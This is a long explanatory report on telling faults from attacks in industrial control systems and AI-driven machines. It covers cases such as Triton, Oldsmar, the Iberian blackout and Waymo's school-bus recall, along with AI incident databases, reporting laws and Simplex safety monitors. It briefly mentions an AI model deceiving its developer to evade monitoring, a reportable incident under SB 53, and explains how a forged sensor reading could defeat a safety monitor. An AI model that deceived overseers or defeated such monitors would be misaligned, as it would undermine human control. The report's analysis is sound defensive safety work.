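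The malware changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. An engineer who took a broken centrifuge apart would have found real mechanical damage, just as after an ordinary failure. The decisive evidence came from a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting, where the Belarusian security company VirusBlokAda found the malware in June 2010. Researchers spent months working out what the code was for, and by November the security company Symantec had established that it searched for motor drives running at unusually high frequencies and altered their speed. This was about a year after the wave of breakages, and the diagnosis might have taken far longer if the malware had not spread beyond its target.

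### The first Triton shutdown

In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controller, a Triconex made by Schneider Electric, is designed to stop the process when conditions become dangerous. E&E News reports that nothing dangerous seemed to be happening. Tests on the controller found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

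In August, safety controllers shut down part of the complex again. E&E News gives the date as 4 August, while Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives 7 August. This time engineers looked beyond the controllers and found unusual traffic from the office network to plant workstations that should have been isolated from it. A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of the complex, then discovered the malware later called Triton. Attackers had compromised at least six safety controllers and could replace the code meant to protect the plant in an emergency. In the worst case, this could have led to a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide or an explosion.

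The people involved disagree about who missed the attack in June. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the August investigation, said that Schneider had pulled logs from the machine and blamed the shutdown on a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. According to the company, the customer removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, but cutting the power had already cleared their memory. The laboratory, which could test only whether the parts worked, found no fault and returned them.

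If Schneider's account is right, the evidence that could have identified the attack disappeared before anyone looked for it, as it would if someone restarted a computer after a Rowhammer attack. The clean test result was still useful, because a controller that shuts down a plant for no visible reason and then passes every test probably has no lasting hardware fault. That leaves a temporary fault, a software defect or interference, and a hardware test can't tell these apart.

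There were also signs outside the safety system. The company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool, and somebody had opened remote sessions from the office network to the engineers' workstations. But engineers, not a security team, are usually responsible for safety controllers, so someone who saw only the controller had little reason to connect it with an antivirus alert.

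According to Gutmanis, the attackers used the extra time between the two shutdowns to run their programs several times. Ahsan and colleagues warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable, as happened here.

The attackers apparently never meant to cause either shutdown. They seem to have wanted to stay hidden in the controllers, but their second mistake exposed them in August. Identifying the attackers took much longer than diagnosing the cause. Investigators first considered a malicious insider, and then a group linked to Iran. In October 2018, 14 months after the second shutdown, the security firm FireEye publicly linked the attack to a research institute in Moscow. FireEye had "high confidence" in the link but no specific evidence that the institute had developed the malware.

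### A pump failure and a disputed lye setting

In November 2011 a water pump burnt out at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. On 8 November the district called in a computer repairman, who found a connection from a Russian internet address, made in June, in the control system's logs. Two days later an Illinois intelligence centre, staffed by state police and federal agencies, circulated a report that an intruder from Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump failed.

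Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, traces the login from Russia to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system. He was on holiday there in June when the district phoned and asked him to look at some data. He logged in under his own name, which appeared in the log beside the Russian IP address. The intelligence centre assumed somebody had stolen his password, and nobody called him to check.

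The login was weak evidence of an attack because it would have been in the log whatever broke the pump. The report also counted months of "glitches" in the remote access system as signs of the intrusion, but Mimlitz attributed these to an old computer and an earlier contractor's badly made changes. An old control system has plenty of oddities, so an investigator who has already decided there was an attack can usually find some that seem to support that view.

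The correction was fast. *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), by ICS-CERT, the US government team that then handled incidents in industrial control systems, stated on 23 November that there was no evidence of an intrusion. This was 13 days after the original report and a week after the team had learned of it. The team and the FBI had interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and analysed the logs. They could rule out the suspected attack before the team had worked out why the pump had failed. Mimlitz later told Zetter that the logs showed an electrical or mechanical failure, and no sign that anyone had switched the control system on and off.

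Nobody has settled what happened at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, on 5 February 2021. According to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, an employee saw somebody log in remotely at about 8 a.m. and thought little of it, because colleagues often did so. At 1:30 p.m. the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rose from 100 parts per million to about 11,000, and the employee put it back. Three days later the county sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to do something bad, and the event became a standard example in congressional hearings on cybersecurity.

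Two years later the FBI told CyberScoop that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. In Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, calls the incident a "non-event" that took two minutes to resolve. According to the article, an employee caused it by clicking the wrong buttons and then reported it.

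Water-ISAC, an information-sharing group for water utilities, had already suggested a third possibility, that an authorized user had made a typing mistake. If the box contained 100 and the user typed 110 without deleting the two old zeros, the result would be 11,000. This fits the reported number well, but it doesn't prove that it happened. An intruder, a confused employee on site or an authorized user who mistyped could each have produced the same setting on the same screen.

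Official accounts of the Oldsmar event still conflict. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, begins by stating that unidentified cyber actors obtained unauthorized access, but the same paragraph ends with the FBI's statement that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. That statement is weaker than Braithwaite's version, in which the FBI concluded that there was no evidence of any outside access. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) treats the event as an attack by an adversary.

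The cause was still uncertain more than two years later, but this made little difference to the water supply. The operator corrected the setting within minutes, and the sheriff estimated in Good Morning America's *Florida city's water treatment system hacked* that 24 to 36 hours would have passed before the public was in danger. The cause does matter for prevention. An intruder would call for better passwords and remote-access controls, while a typing mistake would call for an input box that rejects impossible doses, which would have helped in either case.

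### Ruling out an attack on the Iberian grid

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In five seconds, the Spanish grid lost 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of what the country was using. Ara's *The National Court will investigate the blackout* (2025) reports that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had ruled out a cyberattack by the next day. A judge still opened an inquiry. The court order by the Audiencia Nacional (2025), Spain's National High Court, said that the cause was unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility.

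The judge's caution seems reasonable. A day after the event, Red Eléctrica may have seen no sign of an attack in its own systems, but it could hardly have checked the control centres of all the companies that generate electricity. Many of the first generators to disconnect belonged to other companies.

A government committee divided its investigation of the blackout between a group on cybersecurity and a group on the grid. The cybersecurity group had more than 75 experts, analysed 133 gigabytes of data and ruled out an attack. Modern Power Systems describes this as the largest cybersecurity investigation in Spain's history. The committee approved its report on 16 June, seven weeks after the blackout.

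The judge closed the case on Spain's April 2025 blackout in January 2026. El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* lists the evidence. The military cyber command visited five control centres for power stations, a government cybersecurity office made 12 visits, and the national cybersecurity institute submitted eight reports. None of them found harmful activity. Police also went through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica and found no mention of an intrusion. This last check is the weakest because operators could have missed an attack and so never mentioned it.

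The lack of traces alone would leave some doubt, because a capable attacker may leave none. The case against an attack became much stronger once engineers could explain the blackout without one. The final report by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, came out on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the event. Its 49-member panel found that many factors combined, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (the part of the power flow that operators adjust to keep voltage steady), and generators that reduced output quickly or disconnected. Voltage rose fast and made more generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

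Ordinary weaknesses account for each step and inspections found no intruder, so there is little reason to suspect an attack, although an attacker could in theory have started such a chain by disconnecting a few generators. The two groups' findings support each other, whereas a team that had searched only for hackers could have reported only that it found none.

### Corrupted flight data and driverless cars

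On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on throughout. The aircraft soon recovered, but several people needed hospital treatment and the crew diverted to Tampa.

The crew correctly reported a flight-control problem but did not identify its cause. On 28 November, 29 days later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data critical to the flight controls. It traced the vulnerability to one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that control an aircraft's pitch and roll. About 6,000 aircraft needed a correction before their next normal flight. For most, airlines could simply go back to an earlier version of the software, and they had corrected nearly the whole fleet within a few days.

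Radiation is hard to prove as a cause because a flipped bit leaves no damage, and the computer may soon overwrite it. Some researchers doubted the solar explanation because the Sun had not been unusually active that day, and suggested a cosmic ray from elsewhere. Airbus could not stop either kind of radiation, but the same repair worked for both: airlines could remove the software version that failed to handle a corrupted value. The event was both a data error and a system fault, and the fleet-wide correction dealt with the fault. The flight-control computer contained no AI model.

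Waymo's driverless cars rely on AI to interpret the road and decide how to drive. In September 2025, a video showed one in Atlanta driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo first said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, so the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. On that account, the car was missing information and its software was not obviously at fault.

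An unlucky viewing angle could plausibly explain one such event, but it becomes less plausible as the events add up. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Different cars had made the same mistake in different places, which suggests a shared cause. In December, a little over two months after the Atlanta video, Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles.

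Even this diagnosis was only partial. Waymo had updated the software by 17 November to correct the problem, but the Austin district reported at least five violations that month after Waymo said it had made changes. When a car passes a stopped bus, its software may have failed to recognize the signals, or it may have recognized them and still produced the wrong decision to proceed. These errors need different corrections, but the car's path can look the same in both cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

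Driverless cars record what their sensors detect, which gives their engineers one advantage over those at Maroochy. They can run a recording through corrected software and see whether the car would now stop, much as AISI did with Mythos 5. But they still need recordings of enough different situations, because a correction that works for every recorded bus may fail for one that has its lights at a different height or is half hidden behind a truck.

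### How investigators found the causes

The table gives the time from the first symptom to the correction, except for the Illinois pump, where it starts with the mistaken report.

| Incident | First explanation | Later finding | Time to correction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | installation errors | attack | about 7 weeks | radio log and a renumbered station |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | centrifuges breaking by themselves | attack | about a year | the malware's code |
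| Triton, 2017 | controller malfunction | attack | about 2 months | network traffic and malware, after a second shutdown |
| Illinois pump, 2011 | Russian hackers | no attack, pump failure | 13 days | logs, inspection and the contractor's account |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | intruder | disputed | still open after 2 years | none that settles it |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | unknown, attack suspected | loss of voltage control | 7 weeks to rule out an attack, 11 months to the final report | inspections and a reconstruction of the failure |
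| Airbus A320, 2025 | flight-control problem | probably corrupted data | 29 days | the manufacturer's analysis |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | bus signals out of view | software | over 2 months, with violations after the first fix | repeated violations by different cars |

A control system may have only seconds or minutes to prevent harm, but the fastest of these diagnoses took 13 days. That one required only a conversation with the man whose name was in the log. The mathematical results on diagnosis assume that the relevant readings arrive one after another, but in these incidents the investigators spent most of their time finding out which records they needed, and sometimes had to start collecting them.

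A failed repair was often the best early clue. At Maroochy, the settings kept changing after Hunter Watertech had reinstalled the software, which made an installation error much less likely. Petro Rabigh's controller passed its tests, yet the shutdowns returned. In Austin, Waymo cars kept passing buses after the update. Engineers can use a repair to test their explanation if they write down beforehand what should happen if it is correct. When the problem comes back, they can then reject the explanation. Without a written prediction, they might just repeat the repair.

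Watching for a recurrence can reveal the cause only if the problem repeats. Boden kept attacking for weeks, and the Triton attackers set off a second shutdown. The Oldsmar setting changed only once, for a few minutes, so investigators had no recurrence to observe. They may never establish the cause of a single brief event unless the right records already exist.

### The attacks missing from the list

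The three attacks that engineers first took for faults can appear here only because somebody eventually discovered that they were deliberate. If the Triton attackers had made one mistake instead of two, the June shutdown would probably still count as a controller malfunction.

This distorts the correction times as well as the number of cases. Suppose that owners mistake ten attacks for faults and discover four of them after one, two, two and twelve months. A list of the known cases would give a median of two months, but the other six remain undiscovered, so the typical attack of this kind has still not been recognized. Statisticians call such data censored and can adjust for it if they know how many cases are still open, but here nobody knows that number.

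The known attacks are also unlikely to be typical of the unknown ones. People discovered the known ones because the attacker persisted, the malware spread or part of the plan failed. If an attacker damaged one pump, once, in a way that resembled wear, there would be no second event to investigate. The stealthy attacks described in control theory might not trigger any alarm.

Researchers who compile incidents can filter them further. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) covers only incidents that are disclosed, documented and malicious. This suits a study of attacks, but it excludes false alarms such as the Illinois pump and any attack still recorded as a fault. A disputed event such as Oldsmar may be in one collection and missing from another, depending on when the compilers wrote and whom they believed.

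The publicly known false alarms are a biased sample. A suspected attack on a water supply attracts the press and the FBI, so a mistake is likely to come out, while a company that briefly suspects an attack and then finds a loose cable has no reason to tell anyone. ICS-CERT said it would not normally name an affected utility and did so in Illinois only because the unconfirmed report had already leaked. The Triton plant's June shutdown became widely known only through a conference talk in January 2019, a year and a half after it happened.

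These cases therefore can't show whether people more often mistake attacks for faults or faults for attacks. To estimate that, investigators would have to draw a random sample of failures, including ones everyone regards as ordinary faults, and examine each as thoroughly as a suspected attack. If they checked 100 failures this way and found no attacks, attacks would probably make up less than about 3% of all failures. That figure would cover only the attacks that a thorough investigation can find.

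## What incident records and reporting rules reveal about causes

Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of that kind for AI systems. Some of the public collections of AI incidents, which are built mostly from news reports, label each incident by intent. But "intentional" there usually means that somebody used a working AI system to do harm, so the labels are little help in estimating how often people tamper with the AI systems that run machinery. Mandatory reports to authorities may eventually give a better answer, since several laws now call for operators to state the cause.

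### How the collections label intent

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. By September 2026 its entry numbers had passed 1,690. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions to the database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in news articles they come across, and human editors decide whether each one describes an incident.

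Two groups have coded these incidents for intent. Analysts using a scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, coded an earlier set of 100. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code the whole database. As Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model summarises the reports on an incident and assigns a type of risk, a responsible entity (human, AI or other), an intent and a stage of development. It rates the harm in response to a second request.

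The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection based entirely on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. A model then fills in details such as the type of harm from three articles per event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. But *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists no field for intent among the monitor's fields, so the monitor's data can't show what share of incidents were intentional.

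| Collection | Coded by | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, 100 incidents, CSET scheme | analysts | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| AI Incident Database, 988 incidents, MIT scheme | language model | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| MIT tracker, latest figures, about 1,600 incidents | language model | about half | not stated | not stated |
| OECD monitor | language models | no field | no field | no field |

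The first two rows come from the AI Incident Database and the third from MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*. The jump from 4% to about half partly reflects a change in the incidents, since making deepfake videos is now the most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker. The coders' standards probably matter too. The analysts called the intent unclear in 24 of 100 cases, while the language model chose "other", the category for unclear intent, in 12 of 988. The model therefore assigned an intent in about 99% of cases, but news articles seldom contain enough evidence to do that, so its figures probably overstate how well the causes are known.

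### What "intentional" covers

Under the MIT scheme, an outcome is intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so it doesn't require an attacker, or even a person. Of the 988 incidents, 416 count as intentional. Only 281 of the 988 have a human as the main cause and eight have "other", so the AI system itself must be the main cause of at least 127 intentional incidents.

The risk categories give a better idea of what happened. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* provides a recent breakdown of 1,498 incidents from the tracker.

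| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) shows that malicious actors are the largest category of incidents, but the vast majority of these cases are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A criminal who clones a voice to steal money is using an AI system that works as designed. Attacks on AI systems fall under privacy and security, which also includes accidental leaks of personal data. This category is the closest to deliberate manipulation of a system, but it covers at most 7% of the incidents, and an unknown but probably small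 number of those involve physical machinery.

The scheme doesn't separate data errors from system faults either. In the set of 988, the label "lack of capability or robustness" is on 253 of the 261 system failures. A car that misread a dirty sign and a car with a software defect would both fit that label.

Another scheme in the AI Incident Database does record technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential". However, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has applied any of the database's schemes to all its incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a dedicated field for causes.

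The OECD's proposed reporting form would help only a little in telling causes apart. It has a compulsory question on how the AI system relates to the incident, but one answer combines overreliance with intentional misuse. The same box would cover a doctor who trusted a wrong diagnosis and an official who used facial recognition to spy on people. The form has no specific option for tampering with the AI system. Optional boxes record a link to the training data or the model, but mislabelled and poisoned data would both fit the training data box.

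### Whether coders agree

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people can identify causes from public reports. Two researchers independently coded AI incidents involving children, choosing one main failure for each, and compared their answers on a random sample of 150.

Jiao and colleagues measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two coders agreed on 80% of incidents and chance alone would produce 40%, a score of this kind would be (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67. The study's scores were 0.67 for the type of failure and 0.73 for the type of harm. By convention, a score above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones. The coders had some of their lowest agreement on whether use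 was improper or malicious, a distinction that depends largely on intent.

Engineers with better evidence agreed more. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), they sorted 156 AI service failures into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. When they independently relabelled 31 incidents, their agreement was 0.89 on a similar scale (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). But none of the four causes is an attack, so they did not have to judge intent.

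Language models may label incidents about as consistently as people do. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a model's overlap with two human annotators was 0.76 and 0.81, while the annotators' overlap with each other was 0.66. Those labels described how organisations responded to incidents, not what caused them. The evidence for the MIT tracker is thinner. Its overview states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but gives no figure for intent. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* states that nobody has completed a systematic validation. In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

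Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Two people who read the first news stories about the Illinois water pump would have wrongly agreed that Russian hackers broke it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges three databases into 1,901 incidents and uses two Claude models as coders. Their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated coders, because models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

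### Records from companies and regulators

Aviation has better incident records. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist teams investigate the accidents in the US National Transportation Safety Board's database. The closest equivalent for AI-controlled machines may be the crash reports that driverless-car operators must file with the US road-safety regulator.

Mengesha and colleagues found 537 of these reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reports per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to just under 5.5, although the number of reports almost doubled. The mileage estimate for 2025 relies partly on milestones Waymo announced, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

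These reports give a fairly good count of crashes but not of their causes. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, even if the car was stationary and another driver ran into it. Initial reports can be incomplete, and several companies may report the same crash.

Company records also include only incidents that were detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

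### Why news reports can't give rates

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident has to pass six filters to enter a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's role in it, record it and disclose it. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. Small differences in pass rates compound over the six filters. Suppose 10,000 incidents occur, of which 10% are attacks and the rest are faults. If each attack has a 60% chance of passing each filter and each fault has a 50% chance, about 47 attacks and 141 faults reach the database, so attacks make up about 25% of the recorded incidents.

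Records could also understate the share of incidents caused by attacks, since attackers and companies may both keep an attack quiet. Nobody knows how likely incidents are to pass each filter and be recorded, so we can't reliably estimate the true share from the recorded one.

A rate also needs a denominator, such as miles driven or hours of operation. For most AI systems, nobody publishes one. The denominator for attacks is particularly hard to define because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial organisations and concluded that the data could not support an estimate. In the annual breach reports they used, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 while the total for the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mostly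 to noise and to changes in who supplied the data.

Another problem is that the OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. None of the misjudged incidents described earlier was correctly diagnosed within four days. A monitor like this would often keep the first explanation and leave out the correction, or count the correction as another incident.

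Press-based records can still show that a type of failure has happened and provide cases to study, but they can't show what share of AI failures comes from attacks or whether that share is rising.

### What operators must report, and when

Incident reporting laws can avoid some of these problems because they apply whether or not a journalist takes an interest. NIS2, a 2022 European Union directive, covers essential services such as energy, transport and water. It has applied since October 2024 through national laws, some of which came late. Operators must report significant incidents whether a fault or an attack caused them.

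Suppose a water company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that its pumps are not responding to commands and that the disruption is significant. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday it must send an early warning stating, "where applicable", whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. By 9 a.m. on Thursday it must update that information and add an initial assessment of the severity and impact, along with any technical traces of an intrusion. Within a month of the Thursday notice, it must send a final report that includes the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. Bastion's *NIS 2 Incident Reporting* explains that if the incident is still going on then, the company sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

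Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk AI system two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Under the European Commission's template, providers initially state what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definitive root cause to the final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Article 73 doesn't specifically require providers to say whether they suspect an attack. But until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could prevent the kind of evidence loss that followed the first Triton shutdown.

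Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates, although it is less clear how the amendment affects Article 73 itself.

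The main US reporting law for infrastructure is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives operators 72 hours to report a qualifying cyber incident after they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only when the final rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026, so operators need to check whether the duties have started.

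California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced AI models, not infrastructure operators. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. Such deception might occur without a broken part or an outside attacker. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in 2027.

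| Law | First report due | Question about the cause | Later reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | 24 hours | does the operator suspect a malicious act? | update by 72 hours, final report a month later | in force through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | 2, 10 or 15 days | what is the likely cause? | complete report with root cause | high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
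| CIRCIA (US) | 72 hours | how did the cyber incident happen, as far as known? | updates when important facts change | depends on CISA's final rule |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days or 24 hours | why does the event count as a critical safety incident? | none fixed | in force since January 2026 |

The event that triggers a reporting deadline affects which mistakes the authorities hear about. Under NIS2, a company that mistakes an attack for a fault still has to report any significant disruption, so an official could question its diagnosis. Under CIRCIA, the same company would have no reason to report until it began to suspect a cyber incident. The AI Act's threshold excludes near misses. An event like Oldsmar, where the operator corrected the setting before anyone was harmed, would probably not have to be reported, whatever its cause.

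### An early suspicion that can change

NIS2 requires companies to report any suspicion about the cause within a day and a probable cause within a month, so lawmakers evidently did not expect a reliable diagnosis within 24 hours. ILR, Luxembourg's regulator, says that a company can send the 24-hour early warning before it can define the impact, and even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets reporting stages. Since 11 September 2026, according to Taylor Wessing, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting it, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and submit a final report later.

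Early suspicions can be useful even if they are often wrong. If three water companies report unexplained pump failures on the same day, an authority can look for a common cause that none of them could see alone. But officials have to treat these suspicions as provisional, and they did not do that with the false report about the Illinois pump.

A month may also be too short for a firm diagnosis. The NIS2 final report is due about 33 days after the company discovers the incident. Of the eight misjudged or initially unexplained incidents described earlier, only the Illinois pump failure and the Airbus incident had a corrected explanation by then. The directive's request for a *likely* cause is therefore realistic, and a final report may still need correcting.

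These reports could eventually show how often early diagnoses are wrong. If a national authority received 200 early warnings of suspected malicious acts and the final reports confirmed 60, operators would know that such suspicions were right about 30% of the time. The authority would also need to count the attacks that companies first reported as faults. Such figures would now be hard to compile for AI systems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI Act reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them.

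## Whether to act before the cause is known

European law gives a water company about a month to report the probable cause of a failure, but a problem with its pumps may require a response within minutes. Engineers therefore often design systems to respond to a hazard before anyone knows its cause. This works well when the same response suits both a fault and an attack. When a fault and an attack require different responses, the best choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm the wrong response would do.

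### The case for acting first

Arnaboldi, the security researcher whom Green interviewed, gives the example of a rock on the road. He can't calculate the probability that an attacker will put one there, but it would affect the car exactly as it would if it had landed there by accident. He argues that engineers should assume software will break and some attacks will succeed, and design systems that keep working when this happens.

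The case for acting before the cause is known is strongest when one response works for every cause. Suppose a rule stops a car from exceeding the speed limit on its stored map. If the car misreads a 30 sign as 70, the rule protects people nearby whether the cause was dust, a flipped bit or a sticker. Waiting for a diagnosis would delay the response without improving it. It would also require more equipment because, as Ahsan and colleagues point out, detecting an anomaly and telling a fault from an attack take inherently different techniques.

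### Backup controllers and safe states

Many designs of this kind use the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to test new controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which can be an AI model, normally runs the plant, although nobody has proved it safe. A much simpler, safe controller stands by. A safety monitor selects which controller is in charge.

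Suppose an AI model controls the inlet valve of a water tank. The level can rise by at most 2 cm a minute, and the valve takes three minutes to close. If the monitor hands control to the safe controller, which closes the valve, when 10 cm of room is left, the level rises by at most another 6 cm and the tank doesn't overflow. The monitor needs to measure only the level, so the valve closes whether the model made a mistake, its memory was corrupted or an intruder altered its commands.

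*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for controllers that use large AI models, on the grounds that such controllers should not have unconstrained authority over anything critical to safety. The safe controller's guarantee holds only within the conditions engineers analysed. If the valve has jammed open, neither controller can close it.

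The monitor also depends on its sensors. If someone forges the level reading so that the tank always seems half full, the monitor never hands over control. Bulusu similarly points out that monitoring whether software is running as intended does not stop someone from spoofing a sensor.

Independent sensors can close part of this gap. A mechanical float switch in the tank would still close the valve if the electronic gauge were wrong. A second gauge of the same model might not help, because both could share a design flaw. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared flaws are common in machine-learning components, so copying a component gives limited protection. Different algorithms or different kinds of sensor are less likely to all fail together.

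Some systems can also continue at reduced capacity. Giaretta (2026), in *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks*, imagines a wheeled robot with eight cameras and four arms, where one camera and one arm are critical. If an attack disables two of the other cameras and one of the other arms, the robot can keep working less efficiently. If it loses the critical camera, its software checks whether another camera can take over, and the robot can safely resume work only if one can. The same check would presumably work after an ordinary breakdown.

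When reduced operation isn't possible, the system needs a safe state. A car can usually stop, though stopping on a railway crossing would be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop safely until it lands, and a water plant that shuts down for long enough leaves people without water.

Government guidance largely follows the same approach. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, covers AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also tell operators to build in failsafes that return control to conventional automation or to people, and to set thresholds for doing so. A performance threshold can trigger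 the failsafe before anyone has found the cause. But the agencies also want response plans to cover both malicious activity and AI failures, because the two require different follow-up work.

### The case for diagnosing first

A spare sensor works well against a fault but may be useless against an attack. If two sensors fail independently, each on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But an attacker who controls the network device that both report through can falsify both readings at once. RISE, a Swedish research institute, points out that redundant components can even reduce safety by giving attackers more to target.

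Acting on visible symptoms also fails when an attack produces none. Giaretta gives the example of Stuxnet, one version of which changed the speed of the centrifuges for as little as 30 minutes a month. Ordinary fault tolerance responds only to abnormal output, so it might never respond to an attack like this. Giaretta proposes that a robot also use an intrusion detector to estimate the probability that each device is compromised, with a lower threshold for critical devices. Suppose, hypothetically, that the threshold is 80% for ordinary cameras and 50% for the critical one. If the estimate for every camera were 60%, the robot would take only the critical one out of service. However, the lower threshold would make false alarms most frequent for the devices the robot needs most.

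Diagnosis can also allow a more precise response. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes a program that works out which sensors an attacker has targeted and removes only those from the control loop. In tests, four real and two simulated vehicles completed their missions in 93% of cases. This is good evidence that it helps to find the affected sensor before responding. It is weaker evidence that it helps to find out whether anyone caused the problem deliberately, because removing a broken sensor would probably help in much the same way.

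Some responses need more information than others. Xu and colleagues list three ways to recover from a sensor attack: restart the system, replace suspect readings with a model's estimates, or switch to a special recovery controller. Replacing readings requires knowing which ones are wrong. A restart needs almost no diagnosis, but it can erase the evidence, as cutting the power apparently did after the first Triton shutdown. It also doesn't close off the attacker's access, so the attack may resume.

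An attacker may even want the protective response, because someone who can trigger a plant's emergency shutdown can stop production without damaging equipment. The false terrain alarm similarly kept A320 pilots from landing.

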